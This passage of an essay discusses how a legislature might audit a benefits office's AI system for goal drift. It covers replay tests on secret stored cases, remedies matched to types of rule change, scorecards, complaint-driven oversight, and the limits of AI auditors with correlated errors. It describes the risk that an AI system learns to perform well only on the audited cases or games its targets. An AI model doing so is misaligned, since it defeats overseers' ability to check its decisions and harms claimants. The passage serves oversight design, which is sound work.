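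The AI system must never have access to the store, since it could learn to decide those 500 cases well and others badly. The office will need to add newer cases as circumstances change, but people should decide them by the original standard. If the office instead fills the store with its own recent decisions, the replay becomes a rolling comparison.

### Matching the remedy to the type of change

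An auditor who finds that the office has drifted also needs to know how it drifted, because restoring the old settings fixes only some types of change. Rocco and Thurston proposed observable indicators for telling the types apart and checked them against existing research in political economy. The indicators cover how ambiguous the rules were to begin with, how existing structures shape the change, what resources the agents of change have, and what results from the change. They separate the types fairly well when applied to the benefits office.

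| | Displacement | Layering | Drift by neglect | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ambiguity | Low: "28 days" | Low: a fixed list of documents | Low: "£200 a week" | High: "failed to cooperate" |
| Existing structures | One supervisor guards the setting | The statute protects old rules but permits new checks | Nothing requires an update | The old wording stays in force and covers the new use |
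| Resources of those behind the change | Permission to replace a setting | Permission to add checks | Ability to leave a setting alone | Freedom to interpret |
| Outcome | The new limit applies to every claim | Claimants face more requests | The same rule catches more people | The same rule closes different claims |
| Remedy | Restore the setting or authorise the new one | Review all the checks together and remove some | Update the amount and link it to wages | Define the term and reopen closed claims |

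The third row is easier to fill in for an AI system than for a politician, whose resources may include favours that nobody wrote down. An auditor can read the system's permissions in its configuration. She would still have to find out who chose the system's target.

Suppose six of the 15 unexplained refusals result from the shorter time limit, four from additional checks and five from the new reading of "failed to cooperate". Restoring the 28-day limit would help only the first six claimants. For the next four, the auditor should review all the added checks together, because each may look worthwhile alone. Giving every new check an expiry date would require whoever wants to keep it to justify it. The last five are the hardest to help because the wording never changed, so there is no old text to restore. The office has to write down what the term means, for instance that a claimant fails to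 cooperate only after refusing two interviews.

Some changes will fit more than one column. For example, a new automated check that also applies an old rule more strictly is both layering and conversion, so the office needs both remedies.

### A yearly scorecard and its side effects

The replay test covers decisions, but an institution can also change in who oversees it, who bears the consequences of its mistakes and what its managers boast about. The six parameters that Dedyaev used to compare welfare systems would make a reasonable yearly scorecard. His coding rules require evidence of what happens in practice, not just the text of the regulations. The office should keep that evidence beside each rating, since a rating can stay the same while conditions get worse, as New York's rating for appeals did.

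| Parameter | Evidence to keep beside the rating |
|---|---|
| Declared and actual function | Budget justifications, set against figures on whom the office paid and refused |
| Appeals | Share of decisions reversed, waiting time, who has to prove what, and whether payments continue meanwhile |
| Place in law | Any law that ties a person's entitlement to the software's output |
| Human oversight | How often staff reject what the system proposes |
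| Main performance measure | The figures that managers use in budget requests and press releases |
| Cost of a false alarm | Money wrongly withheld or recovered, and how long claimants waited to get it back |

Two people should rate the office separately and then compare their ratings. They should be careful about answering "not applicable". Dedyaev used it for appeals in Los Angeles and Washington State, where the programmes make no decisions against anyone. The benefits office might wrongly use it for people who abandon their claims, because these people receive no refusal to appeal against, even though they have still lost money.

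Any of these figures can become a target. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997) that audits impose their own values on an organisation, often causing unintended harm. The World Bank's Doing Business indicators, which compared how easy governments made it to run a company, show how strongly such figures can influence policy. *Regulation and its Metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) cites a count of 3,057 sets of reforms that the indicators in some way inspired or triggered. The Bank discontinued the indicators in 2021 after a scandal.

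Power's critics also have a point. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he discusses their complaints that he relied too heavily on Britain, did not explain how the effects persist, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect. His book is therefore better evidence that audits can distort institutions than that they usually do.

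The danger is probably greater with an AI system, which may pursue a target more thoroughly than any manager would. The simplest defence is to state the purpose in the system's instructions but leave out the audit's measures. The legislature can publish the four statements and the method of the replay test but keep the stored cases secret. It also helps to use several measures that are hard to improve all at once by cheating. Radaelli and Rangoni recommend a variety of measures grounded in theory and criticise crude ones, such as the page count of regulations, because a single page can contain a strict prohibition. A count of process adjustments has the same flaw.

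The share of eligible people who get paid is a fairly safe measure for an office to pursue, because the most direct way to raise it is to pay more of them. The office could also raise it by lowering its estimate of how many people are eligible, so a different body, perhaps the national statistics agency, should produce that estimate.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In the audits described so far, the auditor looks for problems without waiting for a complaint. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, calls this "police patrol" oversight and contrasts it with "fire alarms". A legislature on patrol inspects an agency's work on its own initiative. Fire alarms are procedures the legislature sets up so that citizens and interest groups can complain, appeal or sue, and it responds when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued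 that Congress preferred alarms because they require less work from legislators and because people with a stake in a decision often know more about it than an inspector would. Few inspections therefore did not necessarily mean that Congress was neglecting its duty.

Alarms detect sudden injustices better than slow drift. The woman with no fixed address may know that the office treated her badly, but she can't know that the time limit was once 28 days or that other people are giving up too. Many affected people won't complain, just as most people accused of fraud in Michigan never appealed.

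Reporting only the number of appeals can also mislead, because a fall looks like an improvement even if more appeals succeed. Suppose claimants used to lodge 80 appeals for every 1,000 refusals and won 20 per cent of them, and now lodge 50 and win 40 per cent. Appeals have fallen by more than a third, but successful ones have risen from 16 to 20 per 1,000 refusals.

Someone also has to respond to warnings. Hall and Miler (2008) note that procedures for controlling agencies sometimes work only if individual legislators step in, and that scholars know much less about those decisions than about the procedures. The Australian tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging, but the agency kept using it. The benefits office could make part of the response automatic, for example by requiring an outside auditor to investigate any ground on which claimants win ten appeals within a quarter.

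AI may produce more false alarms. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel notes that a detailed comment on a proposed regulation used to indicate that the sender had something at stake, because it took effort to write. According to an investigation he cites, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the repeal of American net neutrality rules in 2017 were fabricated, and that was before generative AI made convincing fakes almost effortless to produce. Complaints about real claims should count for more than general comments because the office can verify them more easily by matching each one to a file.

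To find people who don't complain, the office needs to look outside its own files. Suppose 3,000 people abandon a claim in one quarter. Interviewers reach 200 of them, chosen at random, and find that 50 were eligible and still needed the money. That suggests about 750 such people in the quarter, with a margin of error of roughly 180 either way. The true number may be higher, because people who have lost their home or their phone are harder to reach. Even so, the 200 phone calls would give the office information it can't get by replaying stored claims.

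### Whether AI should do the auditing

AI could make these audits much cheaper. A program can replay the stored cases every night, and a language model can read every appeal and every log entry. In an essay on the future of bureaucracy, Caputo argues more broadly that AI could make agencies easier to scrutinise. Broughel replies that this assumes the reasoning an agency displays is the reasoning it used. In his view, much of the process the public sees is a formality, and officials whose incentives stay the same will use AI to make their justifications look better without improving their decisions.

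In his response, published with Broughel's article, Caputo calls the danger "scrutability theater" and accepts that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks Congress, the courts and the public could use advanced AI to examine agencies' decisions directly, which would give officials a reason to improve those decisions.

For goal drift, Broughel's warning applies most clearly to the log, where an AI system explains its own adjustments. It applies less to a replay test or a survey of abandoned claims, because neither relies on anyone's stated reasons. Caputo's hope depends on access to records. A claimants' group with a good AI model can't replay cases that the office refuses to release, and even New York's chief auditor couldn't get the data behind the state's figure for prevented fraud. So a right to the records seems at least as important as better AI.

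An AI auditor may also share the blind spots of the system it audits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, having the same developer added only about two percentage points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The models studied are now old, and answering test questions differs from assessing benefits claims, but an office should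 not assume that buying its auditor from another company solves the problem.

Adding more AI auditors has limits too. In the model that Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow from reliability engineering, a fraction γ (gamma) of faults escapes every reviewer of the same kind for the same reason. Each reviewer misses a fraction q of the others independently, so the chance that a fault escapes k reviewers is

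γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

If all reviewers share a weakness that hides 10 per cent of faults (γ), and each independently misses 20 per cent of the rest (q), one reviewer misses 28 per cent of faults, two together miss 13.6 per cent and three together miss 10.7 per cent. Adding more reviewers can't bring the figure below 10 per cent. If three reviewers each missed 28 per cent but shared no weakness, only about 2 per cent of faults would escape all of them.

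Human reviewers may not catch everything an AI auditor misses, because both may find the same cases hard. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast screening, where tumours that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. It proposes giving a clinician and a model the same cases, recording which errors they share, and repeating the exercise after every change to the system. Nobody has yet tried this in a working clinic, and frequent software updates would make it laborious, but an office could easily adapt it. Suppose an outside body plants the same 40 harmful adjustments in the work reviewed by a supervisor and an AI auditor, and each misses 10. If they miss different ones, together they catch all 40. If they share eight of the misses, they catch 32, only two more than either would alone.

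Ghanem and Al-Bander would also grade the audit itself, from 0 to 3, on who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor and the audited system share, and how hard it would be to falsify the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit would score 0 if an office's own staff checked its AI system with a second copy of the same model, using logs that the vendor controls. Replacing the second copy with a simple program that counts documents and deadlines would remove the shared model, but the overall grade would rise only to 1, because the staff would still answer to the same managers and the vendor could still alter the logs. Using assumed values, they calculated that a conventional internal audit of this sort finds only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends heavily on the assumptions, particularly that nine-tenths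 of the second model's misses have a cause it shares with the first.

Much of the audit does not need a language model. A short program that anyone can inspect will reliably count requests per claimant, compare a deadline with its authorised value and run the sign test. A language model is more useful for searching thousands of appeals for a common complaint, which people can then check against the files. Judging whether a change serves the purpose should stay with people who have the original statements in front of them and did not approve the adjustments. The legislature's own audit office could employ those people, hold the stored cases and choose the harmful adjustments for the test, so that neither the AI system nor managers who take credit for its savings could influence any of the three.
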